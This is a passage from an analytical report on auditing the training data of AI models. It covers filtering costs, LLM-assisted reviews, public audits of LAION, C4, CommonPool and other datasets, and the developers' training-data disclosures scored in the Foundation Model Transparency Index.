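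*TBDFiltering* (2026) reports an experiment that trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 model on 172 billion tokens of web text. Models trained on text chosen by a filter did significantly better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random selection. *CuraWeb* (2026) tracks the average quality score of a collection through successive stages of cleaning. The score was 0.30 after removing near-duplicates, 0.44 after filtering for value, and 0.52 after a final weighted selection.

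This work complicates the asymmetry of advances. Researchers do reward improvements to datasets, and companies pay for them, when the improvements make models perform better. The neglected work is the kind that leaves test scores unchanged. A filter for quality and a check for harm, consent or legality can reach opposite verdicts on the same page, as these invented examples show:

| Page | Filter for quality | Check for harm, consent or legality |
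| --- | --- | --- |
| Pirated chemistry textbook | keep | remove, because there is no licence |
| Well-written blog about a named child's illness | keep | find out whether the family agreed |
| Fluent essay defending racial segregation | probably keep | flag as harmful |
| Recipe page stuffed with repeated keywords | remove | no objection |

A developer that says it cleaned its data carefully may have removed only pages like the last one. Consent is especially hard to check because the data usually doesn't record it. A holiday photograph, for example, may not show whether the people in it agreed to let a company train a model on it.

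Companies have reasons to remove some harmful content. Amazon scanned for abuse images, which are illegal to possess, and even the Google team that relaxed its other filters removed pornography. Both kinds of content posed a legal or reputational risk to the company, and software could do most of the detection. Neither is true of a stereotype spread across a million ordinary captions, or of a blog post whose author never learns that a company used it. If Mohri and colleagues are right, cheaper compute will also weaken the motive to filter for quality, and developers will have less reason to look closely at their data.

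### Inspection by AI models

Language models can now do some of the reading. Levi and colleagues at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, compared six AI models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The videos covered alcohol and drugs, death and conflict, or children's content. The table shows precision, the share of flags that were correct, and recall, the share of risky videos that were flagged.

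| Reviewer | Cost | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $974 | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 84% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 94% | 83% |

The cheapest model in the table cost about a thirty-fifth as much as the human reviewers and caught nearly as many risky videos. Some of the other models' mistakes were basic. Two models classified a video about a lawn-care company, titled "grass dealer", as being about drugs, and all six models misjudged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The models generally performed worse in languages other than English.

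More than half of the test videos were risky, which makes precision look better than it would in a typical dataset. Going by the published figures, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23 percent of the harmless videos, and the human reviewers about 2 percent. In a dataset of a billion mostly harmless items, the model's rate would produce around 230 million false alarms and the reviewers' rate around 20 million. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but searching for something rare requires a far lower error rate.

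Reading a whole dataset with a language model is also still expensive compared with collecting it. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, estimated the cost for the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a dataset that extends FineWeb's method to more than a thousand languages. Classifying all 26.5 million documents once, from their first 400 characters, would cost about $90,000 with the software they used, or $12,000 at the model's basic price. At those rates, a billion documents would cost between $465,000 and $3.4 million. Paying people $15 an hour to read a billion extracts, at 15 seconds each, would cost over $60 million. But even $465,000 is more than 90 times what the LAION team expected to pay for a billion image-text pairs.

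Šuppa and colleagues found a much cheaper method for one kind of audit. They asked an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, to look for systematic faults without telling it what kind to expect. The agent could count and sort documents freely but could read at most 300. For each fault it wrote a simple test, such as a list of web hosts or a limit on the number of obscene words, which ordinary software could apply to the whole dataset.

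Three runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each and together produced seven tests. The biggest discovery was a group of 1.4 million machine-generated pages on free hosting services, which made up 5 percent of the documents and 12 percent of the words. FineWeb2's own filters had not removed them. Other tests found pornographic spam and Czech text labelled as Slovak. Running all seven tests over the entire dataset took 0.7 seconds.

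A native speaker then judged documents from each test without knowing where they came from. For six of the tests, 53 to 100 percent of the documents were faulty, compared with 8 percent of a random sample. The seventh test, meant to find machine translations, picked out documents no worse than average. The results rest on one person's judgement of 255 documents and don't measure how many faults the tests missed.

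The agent may have been unnecessary. Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same language model, without tools, 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule. When the rule selected the documents that the language-identification program had been least sure about, the model produced four successful tests, more than any run of the agent, for $1.03. Unlike the model alone, the agent also counted how many documents each test affected and helped to explain why the original filters had missed them.

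Finding widespread faults in text now costs a few dollars and takes some hours of a native speaker's time, which almost any university group could manage. The faults in this study were junk and mislabelled languages, which a reader can recognise from the page itself. An agent that reads 300 documents is unlikely to come across something that occurs once in a million, and it cannot tell whether an author gave permission. The low cost also depended on work that others had already done. The tests ran so quickly because they used language scores, counts of obscene words and duplicate counts that came with the dataset, and Šuppa and colleagues say that several of the faults were visible only because FineWeb2's published records are so detailed.

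## What audits of open datasets found, and who did them

Small teams did most of the audits that led to changes in well-known datasets. A doctoral student and a start-up's chief scientist prompted the withdrawal of Tiny Images in 2020, and a report by one Stanford researcher led the makers of LAION-5B to take it offline for eight months. None of the three worked for the datasets' makers, and they didn't need permission because anyone could download the data.

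### Slurs in Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University built Tiny Images by entering nouns from WordNet into image search engines and labelling each picture with the noun used to find it. An auditor could therefore read the list of about 75,800 nouns and count the pictures under each one. Prabhu and Birhane (2020) did this in *Large image datasets* and found racist and misogynistic slurs among the labels. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a single racial slur, VentureBeat reported, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". Vinay Prabhu worked at the privacy start-up UnifyID. Abeba Birhane was a doctoral student at University College Dublin and at Lero, a software research centre partly funded by the Irish government and the European Union.

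Prabhu and Birhane had asked the makers to delete the offensive categories. The makers instead withdrew the whole dataset, in the same week that a news site, The Register, alerted MIT to the findings. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) quotes the makers' explanation that the pictures were too numerous and, at 32 by 32 pixels, too small for people to check reliably. That reason applies less to the labels, since one person could read all 75,800 nouns in about 105 hours, at five seconds each. But deleting the offensive categories would still have left in any voyeuristic photographs filed under harmless words.

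Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) attributes the dataset's withdrawal to Prabhu and Birhane's research, but they say it was a response to press coverage. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Large Image Datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2021), appeared about six months after the dataset was withdrawn.

The same study examined the 1,000-category subset of ImageNet. It used ready-made models to count the people in each picture, estimate their age and gender, and score the picture for nudity. Five categories of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts stood out, and the researchers searched by hand and confirmed 62 pictures as pornographic, voyeuristic or otherwise degrading to women. That is a minimum, because they used the models' results to choose where to look. A model found a face in 83,436 pictures, about 6 percent of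 the total. The study's figure of 8 to 10 percent for people in the dataset is the number of people divided by the number of pictures, so one team photograph counts many times.

Prabhu and Birhane also used a commercial face-search engine to match women in some of the pictures to their real names. They told the dataset's makers about this but did not publish the number or location of the pictures, because that would have helped others find the women.

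### LAION-400M and the word "hot"

LAION released LAION-400M in 2021, with 414 million image-text pairs and a web page for searching them. Users soon complained that searches for ordinary words returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu (by then an independent researcher) and Emmanuel Kahembwe of the University of Edinburgh investigated. Science Foundation Ireland partly supported Birhane's work.

Birhane and colleagues found that searches for "Aunty", "Mummy" and "Nigerian" returned pictures from pornographic websites. However, the search page used CLIP to choose its results, so the fault might have been CLIP's rather than the dataset's. To check, they downloaded all the captions and web addresses and searched them directly. They took every caption containing a given word, such as "Desi", which South Asians use for people and things from their region. They then counted how many of these captions,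 or the addresses of their pictures, contained at least one of seven terms, including "porn", "hot", "adult", "sex" and "rape".

| Word in the caption | Captions | With a listed term | Of these, tagged by LAION as unlikely to be sexual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 9,327 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 4,013 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.5%) | 1,623 |

The true share of "Desi" pictures that are pornographic could be higher or lower than 34.1 percent, because that figure counts pictures whose caption or address contains any of seven terms. A caption about a hot Desi curry would count, and so would an advertisement for Desi clothes in adult sizes. The study does not specify whether a term had to be a whole word. If it did not, "hot" would also match "photo", "hotel" and "screenshot", and "photo" is very common in the addresses of pictures. The count also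 misses any pornographic picture whose caption and address contain none of the terms.

The figure also covers only captions that contain the word "Desi". These 34,516 captions are less than 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, so even if all of them led to pornography, the rate for the whole dataset would hardly change.

The count would have been much more informative if the team had also run the same seven terms on a random set of captions, to learn how often they turn up by chance, and read a few hundred of the matches. Comparing the three words partly makes up for this. The terms matched 16.5 percent of the "Nun" captions, so if harmless matches are equally common for all three words, they affect at most 16.5 percent of the "Desi" captions. More than a sixth of the "Desi" captions would then be sexual. So the evidence that the dataset sexualises some groups of women more than others is reasonably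 good, although the percentages are unreliable.

LAION's detector rated 79 percent of the flagged "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be sexual, which could mean that the detector missed a lot of pornography or that the word list flagged a lot of harmless pictures. Birhane and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that their string matching is crude.

The choice of method can change such estimates severalfold. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of Common Crawl in which Luccioni and Viviano classified 4 to 5 percent of the text as hate speech using one method and almost 18 percent using another that required only a single phrase from a list.

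A separate test showed how the filter could make the data worse. LAION-400M kept an image and its caption only if CLIP gave the pair a similarity of at least 0.3. The auditors tried two captions on a portrait of the American astronaut Eileen Collins. One calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, and one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. The filter would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the false one. The auditors chose this example to make a point, so it shows that the error is possible but not how often it happens.

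Birhane and colleagues praised the dataset's release, because researchers outside the largest companies had never been able to examine data on this scale. They asked LAION for a research-only licence rather than withdrawal, which they argued would make the data harder to study without fixing the underlying problems. LAION released the much larger LAION-5B in 2022.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

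David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse, mainly with the fingerprint-matching tool PhotoDNA. The researchers did not view the material, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the matches to child-protection organisations, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

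Thiel's report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) identified 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, about one in 5.8 million of its links. The search covered only part of the dataset, and SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) concluded that there were probably thousands more.

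LAION took the dataset down as soon as it learned of the report, and released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared fingerprints of its pictures with lists from the Canadian centre, Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and Thiel. Nobody had to open a suspect link, because LAION had already computed the fingerprints in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping pictures.

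| Source of the list | Matches in LAION-5B |
| --- | --- |
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| **All three, without duplicates** | **2,236** |

Thiel's list accounts for more than three-quarters of the matches, although it contained only 3,114 fingerprints and the two organisations' lists contained about 16 million. Without his list, LAION would have found at most 1,147 links, about half the total. Besides alerting people to the problem, the audit therefore produced much of the information needed to fix it.

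LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to known abuse images and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. LAION is probably right that many of these links no longer work. But the larger estimates concerned images that nobody had yet identified, which a bound on known images does not cover. The bound is doubtful even for known images, because LAION used fingerprints that change completely when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture. An altered copy would match only if that exact copy was on one of the lists.

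LAION could not publish the links it had removed, because the list would have shown people where to find illegal material. It removed tens of millions of other pairs at the same time, most of them harmless, and told people with old copies to delete everything missing from the new version. Anyone comparing the two versions can therefore see which pairs were removed, but not which few were illegal. *MONET* relied on this revision as its safety review in 2026.

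Hye Jung Han, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, prompted a further correction by sending LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed every match.

LAION and Stanford disagreed about how Stanford had handled its findings. LAION complained that it heard about the report from Bloomberg the day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have let LAION remove the links sooner. Fortune (2023) reports that Stanford also asked people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, that version stayed on Hugging Face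 until the week of the re-release, when the company Runway removed it. Runway called this a planned retirement of old models.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection later audited NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures for training nudity detectors. It used fingerprint matching and also had its own staff review pictures, which few organisations may legally do. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 pictures that the centre knew or suspected to be abuse images or other harmful material involving minors. That is about one in 1,000, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B, presumably because much of NudeNet came from pornographic websites.

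NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019. The host removed the pictures after the centre sent a notice. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, or used a classifier trained on it. The centre checked 50 of them and found that 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used the classifier. It did not search for abuse images that were new to it.

### Résumés in CommonPool

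*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) is an audit of personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The six authors included computer scientists and lawyers, mostly at the University of Washington, and one also worked for Amazon. In April 2025 they downloaded the official small version, a random sample of one pair in a thousand.

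Their search for résumés shows what the "Desi" count lacked. They ran text-recognition software on the pictures, searched the results for terms such as "curriculum vitae", and then looked at what they had found:

| Stage | Pictures left |
| --- | --- |
| Text contained a résumé-related term | 3,770 |
| Link still worked | 3,634 |
| Showed a legible résumé or cover letter that did not look fake | 805 |
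| Matched a real person online on at least three details | 168 |

Only 22 percent of the pictures the auditors could open were actual résumés, so a count of keyword matches would have been more than four times too high. Each picture in the sample stands for about 1,000 in CommonPool, which gives an estimate of 168,000 résumés of people with a public profile. Allowing for chance, the range is 136,000 to 200,000. The often-quoted "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range and counts only people with a public profile. By the same arithmetic, CommonPool has roughly 800,000 legible and apparently genuine résumés, although some may be templates or invented examples.

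Some résumés gave home addresses, disabilities or the birth dates of children. Hong and colleagues also found passports, credit cards with their security codes, and a picture of an unconscious child in hospital, captioned with the child's full name. CommonPool's makers had supplied software that blurs faces on download, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses faces in at least 100 million pictures.

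The audit covered mainly English text, so it probably missed many documents in other languages. The auditors also couldn't see everything CommonPool once linked to, because 21.4 percent of the links had stopped working since 2023. In about a fifth of these cases, the website refused access. People who downloaded CommonPool early may still have the missing pictures, but later auditors can't inspect them.

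CommonPool's documentation had already warned that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data and was meant for academic research. But its licence allows commercial use, and people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether any well-known commercial model had been trained on CommonPool, because developers often don't name their training data.

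### C4 and the text its filters removed

Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's archive for April 2019. They published the program that produced it, but running the program took considerable computing power. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, later put a finished copy online for anyone to download.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined this copy in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Most of the eight authors worked at the Allen Institute or the University of Washington. They found that the largest source of text was Google's patent search site, and that some of this text was machine-translated from foreign patents. They also found a surprising amount of text from US military websites, as well as questions from tests that researchers use to evaluate language models.

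They then studied the pages that C4's filters threw out, which they could recover because Common Crawl's archive is also public. One filter removed any page containing a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only about 31 percent belonged to groups of mainly sexual text. The filter removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 percent of those in White-aligned English. A program assigned the dialects, and such programs make many mistakes, but the difference is large.

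Unlike slurs in a list of labels, this fault was caused by the cleaning itself. An auditor who had only the finished dataset would have seen less African American English than expected, but could not have told whether the filter had removed it or the web contained little of it.

In 2023, journalists at *The Washington Post* investigated C4, Google's open dataset, with help from the Allen Institute. They ranked about 10 million of its websites by how much text each had contributed. A site known for pirated e-books came 190th, and two sites that published voter registration records, from Colorado and Florida, were in the top 100. The article let readers search for their own websites, so a blogger with no technical training could check whether C4 contained their work. Its headline referred to the websites that make "AI like ChatGPT" sound smart, but the investigation could not cover the data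 behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Volunteers and many languages

An auditor needs to understand the data, and few small teams can read more than a handful of languages. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) therefore recruited volunteers from across the field. Its 52 authors included staff at Google and members of Masakhane, a grassroots network for research on African languages. They judged samples of about 100 sentences from each of 205 collections in five public datasets.

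At least 15 of the 205 collections had no usable text, and in many others less than half the sentences were acceptable. The worst collections were mostly in languages with little text online. In CCAligned, a set of web pages paired with their translations, more than 10 percent of the content was pornographic for 11 languages, and the figure reached 24 percent for English paired with Oromo, as Birhane and colleagues note. A rate of 24 percent in a sample of 100 sentences has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is easily small enough to show that the data has a serious problem.

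The volunteers often spotted faults in languages they did not speak, because some faults, such as a page of product codes, are recognisable in any language. One of the five datasets, mC4, came from Google, and Google staff helped to publish the unflattering findings about it. Google researchers, including Caswell, later released MADLAD-400, a multilingual dataset they had first audited by hand.

### Licences and consent

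The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers led from MIT, investigated whether people may legally use open datasets. In its first audit, in 2023, it traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting websites. The websites omitted the licence for more than 70 percent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did give were wrong. A developer who relied on these websites could easily break a dataset's licence terms without knowing it.

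In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the group examined about 14,000 web domains used in C4 and two other open datasets, including how their instructions to crawlers had changed over time. In a single year, websites that supplied about 5 percent of C4's text had barred crawlers completely. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the share was at least 28 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for about 45 percent of C4's text.

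These restrictions came after Common Crawl had copied the pages in 2019, so they show what website owners want now and do not prove that the original collection broke any rule. A website's owner may also have different wishes from the people who wrote its text or appear in it. The audit therefore measures only whether website owners consent now, and researchers could not have measured even that if the dataset's sources had been undisclosed.

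### Search tools and the newest checks

The Allen Institute has also built datasets and tools that make audits easier for others. In 2023 it published Dolma, a dataset of about three trillion tokens, together with the programs that filtered it. *What's In My Big Data?*, also from 2023, introduced software for counting and searching, and applied it to ten datasets totalling 35 terabytes. About half the documents in two of them, RedPajama and the English part of LAION-5B, were duplicates. Another tool, infini-gram, finds every occurrence of a phrase among trillions of tokens in a fraction of a second. In 2025 the institute released OLMoTrace, which takes an answer from one of the institute's language models and finds passages with the same wording in the training data.

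Other groups have used these open datasets for research that has little to do with harm. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) studies the stories in Dolma and releases labelled passages for others to build on, but warns that the labels could help somebody find sensitive personal accounts. Researchers also use open datasets to test audit methods. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) evaluates a way of detecting whether a model was trained on a given text. It uses 11 models trained on Dolma or on the Pile, another open dataset, because their training texts are known.

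Šuppa and two colleagues carried out the October 2026 audit of Slovak web text in FineWeb2. Each run cost under $3. The three worked at universities and a research institute in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and one also worked at Cisco. The European Union and Slovakia's education ministry provided funding. FineWeb2's makers had said that they could not test every language and had asked users to check their own.

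The network of machine-generated pages, the team's biggest find, hardly existed before 2022 but made up 38.7 percent of the Slovak text in one crawl from early 2023. An audit of the 2021 data would have missed it, so a dataset that grows with each crawl needs repeated audits. Some of the original cleaning had worked well. Placeholders for deleted contact details appeared in 3.74 percent of the sampled documents, while only 0.009 percent still contained a real email address.

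Some website owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. In a November 2026 check of FineWeb, *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identified 36 pages from one such maze in two of Common Crawl's archives, then searched for them in the 443 million FineWeb documents made from those archives. One page had passed FineWeb's filters, and its language detector had classified the page as English with 98.5 percent confidence.

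Only one of the 36 pages survived, which suggests that the filters remove most such pages, but with so few cases the true survival rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 15 percent. The researchers could measure it only because the raw archive and the filtered dataset are both public. With a company's private dataset, an outsider might know the source material but could not see what remained after filtering.

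### What small teams could and could not do

Two people audited Tiny Images, three audited LAION-400M, and Thiel is the only named author of the LAION-5B report. Small teams often succeeded, but nobody can calculate their success rate because teams that found nothing interesting or gave up halfway usually published nothing.

There is less evidence that unfunded teams did this work. The successful teams generally had some funding but mostly lacked large budgets. Birhane had a public research grant, Thiel worked for a Stanford research group, and the Slovak team had European funding. Prabhu's part in the LAION-400M audit and the volunteers' work on multilingual data come closest to unpaid research, but both relied partly on salaried colleagues.

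Whether an audit was feasible depended more on the kind of question than on the size of the team. One person can show in an afternoon that a list of labels contains a slur. Estimating how common something is takes a random sample and careful reading, as in the CommonPool audit. Finding illegal images takes the cooperation of an organisation that holds fingerprints of them, so Thiel could not have done his audit alone. Auditing 205 collections in dozens of languages took 52 people.

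Publicity also affected how dataset owners responded. MIT acted on Tiny Images after a call from a news site, and LAION heard about the abuse images from a reporter, but the criticisms of LAION-400M did not lead LAION to withdraw it. The severity of the findings could explain much of this difference, since abuse images are illegal and stereotypes are not. Still, auditors may have more trouble getting a dataset corrected if no journalist is interested in their findings. Withdrawal was only a partial remedy, because researchers kept using old copies and derivatives of the datasets.

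### Why open datasets look worse

Nearly all these audits required the data to be open. Suppose ten organisations each have a dataset in which one picture in a million is illegal, and two of them release theirs. Auditors find illegal pictures in those two but can't inspect the other eight. Someone judging by news reports would conclude that open datasets are more dangerous, although all ten contain illegal pictures at the same rate. This is a *selection effect*, because whether a dataset is open determines which faults people hear about.

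Prabhu and Birhane criticised JFT-300M, a private Google dataset of more than 300 million pictures, but could not examine it. They instead examined Open Images, a public Google dataset that they describe as JFT-300M's open variant, and found photographs of children used without consent. They took this as a hint that JFT-300M had the same problem, which is plausible but unproven.

Stanford researchers found 1,008 links to abuse images in LAION-5B, which caused a public scandal and led to the dataset's withdrawal. Amazon confirmed 4,376 abuse images, more than four times as many, in web data it scanned before training, and no outside auditor has inspected that collection. The rate could still be lower than LAION-5B's, since Amazon has not said how many files it scanned, but the comparison shows that public scandals are a poor guide to which datasets contain illegal images.

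Open datasets could be worse than private ones in some respects. LAION began in 2021 as a nonprofit founded by a German high-school teacher, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), and it could not afford the checks that a large company can. But outsiders have helped correct LAION-5B, which they could not do for a company's private dataset. Birhane and colleagues think it almost certain that large companies' automatic filters leave in the same kinds of material. Both kinds of dataset rely on web pages, which supports their view, but companies may have better filters, and audits of open data cannot show whether they do.

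Some findings also apply to closed datasets because companies use the same tools. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* audits a LAION model that scores how attractive a picture is. LAION used the model to select pictures for a dataset that helped train early versions of Stable Diffusion, and companies have used it to select pictures for internal datasets. Any bias in its scores may therefore affect datasets that outsiders cannot see.

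The selection effect also gives developers a reason to keep data private, because LAION suffered for releasing its data while a company that released nothing faced no comparable audit. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs might make developers more secretive. LAION now asks people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. This may discourage misuse, but it could also put off auditors who, like Prabhu in 2021, have no institutional affiliation.

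| Dataset | Auditors | Access and method | Main finding | Main limit | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiny Images | Prabhu and Birhane; start-up and university, partly public funding | download; counted pictures per label | slurs used as labels | did not review all the pictures | withdrawn in 2020 |
| LAION-400M | Birhane and colleagues; two universities and an independent researcher, partly public funding | search page and captions; matched words | listed terms in 34.1% of "Desi" matches | not a measure of prevalence | LAION released a larger dataset |
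| LAION-5B | Thiel; Stanford | links; matched fingerprints | 1,008 links to known or likely abuse images | searched only part of the data | withdrawn in 2023, revised in 2024 |
| NudeNet | Canadian Centre for Child Protection; charity | pictures; fingerprints and staff review | nearly 680 abusive or harmful pictures | mostly known images | host removed the pictures |
| CommonPool | Hong and colleagues; universities, one author also at Amazon | 0.1% sample; software, then reading | 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of traceable people | mainly English, many dead links | no change known by the time of the audit's publication |
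| C4 | Dodge and colleagues; nonprofit and university | download; compared kept and removed pages | filter removed minority dialects more often | program guessed the dialects | others used the open copy |
| C4 | *The Washington Post*, with the Allen Institute | download; ranked websites | pirated books and voter records | says nothing certain about ChatGPT | public search tool |
| Five multilingual datasets | Kreutzer and colleagues; Google staff and volunteers | download; read samples | at least 15 of 205 collections unusable | about 100 sentences each | Google made an audited dataset |
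| C4 and two others | Data Provenance Initiative; volunteers | source lists; read crawler rules and terms | terms restrict about 45% of C4 | current wishes, not those of 2019 | published its records for reuse |
| Slovak FineWeb2 | Šuppa and colleagues; universities and institute, EU and Slovak funding | download; AI agent, then a native speaker | machine-generated pages, 5% of documents | one reader, 255 documents | released reusable tests |
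| FineWeb | *Anti-AI in the Wild* | download; searched for known trap pages | one of 36 pages survived | very few cases | too recent to judge |

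## What developers disclose about their training data

Most of what outsiders know about commercial models' training data comes from the companies that trained them, and some disclose far more than others. In the main survey of the companies' openness, IBM received every available point for training-data disclosure, while Midjourney and Mistral received none.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a survey of what AI developers disclose, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the main model of each of 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information, such as the size of the training dataset, and a company gets one point for disclosing it. The score measures only disclosure, so a company that treats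 its data workers badly can still earn the point for working conditions by describing them.

The team asked 23 companies to report on their practices, and seven did. It compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and the average score rose by almost ten points. A high score therefore partly reflects a company's willingness to answer questions.

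Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve are about how the company acquired it, including the five largest public datasets, the five largest sources of licensed data and the name of any web crawler. Three are about processing. The other five are about the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether anyone outside the company has direct access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for somebody else to recreate it.

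| Company | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) | Whole index (of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 12 | 5 | 95 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 46 |
| Google | 4 | 0 | 41 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 14 |
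| xAI | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The average company earned 15 percent of the points for data properties, the lowest result for any topic in the index. Only IBM and Writer earned points there for anything other than stating how much data they used. A company can also earn full marks for data acquisition while leaving out a lot, because the scorers ask only about the five largest sources of each type. A collection containing abuse images could go undisclosed if it were the sixth largest.

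### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, which looks like a sharp turn towards secrecy. But five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition were missing from the 2025 one, and four new companies took their place. The published scores make it possible to separate this change from the rest:

| Companies | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 |
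| The nine scored in both years, in 2024 | 55.3 |
| The same nine, in 2025 | 49.2 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 |

About two-thirds of the fall comes from a change in which companies the team scored. Losing five mostly high-scoring companies accounts for 2.6 points, and adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, accounts for another 8.5.

The remaining six points come from a drop in the average score of the same nine companies. Mistral's loss of 37 points and Meta's loss of 29 account for all of that drop. The other seven companies gained a combined 11 points, because large rises at IBM and Writer outweighed smaller falls among the rest.

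The criteria also became stricter. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Nobody has published scores for the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 criteria, so the effect of the new criteria can't be separated from changes in what companies disclosed.

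Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. Mistral was among the companies that stopped submitting reports, which may explain much of the fall in its score.

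Companies' low scores for data in the transparency index are better evidence of secrecy than the fall in the average score, because companies also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024. The AI Index 2026 findings on undisclosed dataset sizes and training code support this. No 2026 edition of the transparency index seems to have appeared by early December, so the latest scores describe models from the first half of 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3.

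Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because IBM faces the same law and disclosed everything the team asked for. The four companies in the index that mainly serve other businesses, including IBM, earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the data, compute and other resources behind their models. Business customers, unlike people using free chatbots, can presumably insist on such information before they sign a contract.

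### More open papers, more closed models

Published AI research, by contrast, has become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences for details that would help others repeat the work. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open datasets rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024. The share with neither fell from 29 to 4 percent.

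A paper counts as having an open dataset if it uses a well-known public one, even if its authors released no data. Most of the improvement since 2014 was in code. The share of papers with open code rose from 13 to 69 percent, while the share using open datasets rose from 68 to 91 percent. The language model checked only whether a paper gave a link to code, not whether the link worked or the code was complete.

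The share of papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and was lower by 2024. This study counts every paper with a company author, including joint papers, so a shift from company-only papers to joint ones can't explain the decline. Growth in the number of university papers could explain it, and the number of company papers may not have fallen.

From 2018, company-affiliated papers were also better documented than purely academic ones. The team compared the two groups on each type of information at each conference in each year. Company papers did better in 200 of the 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177. The overall difference is small enough to be chance, but it combines an academic lead in the early years with a company lead later.

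Papers can become more open on average while companies become more secretive. Suppose a conference has 900 university papers and 100 company papers, and the companies then decide not to publish 50 papers that had no open code or data:

| Open papers | University | Company | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 630 of 900 (70%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |
| After | 630 of 900 (70%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 670 of 950 (71%) |

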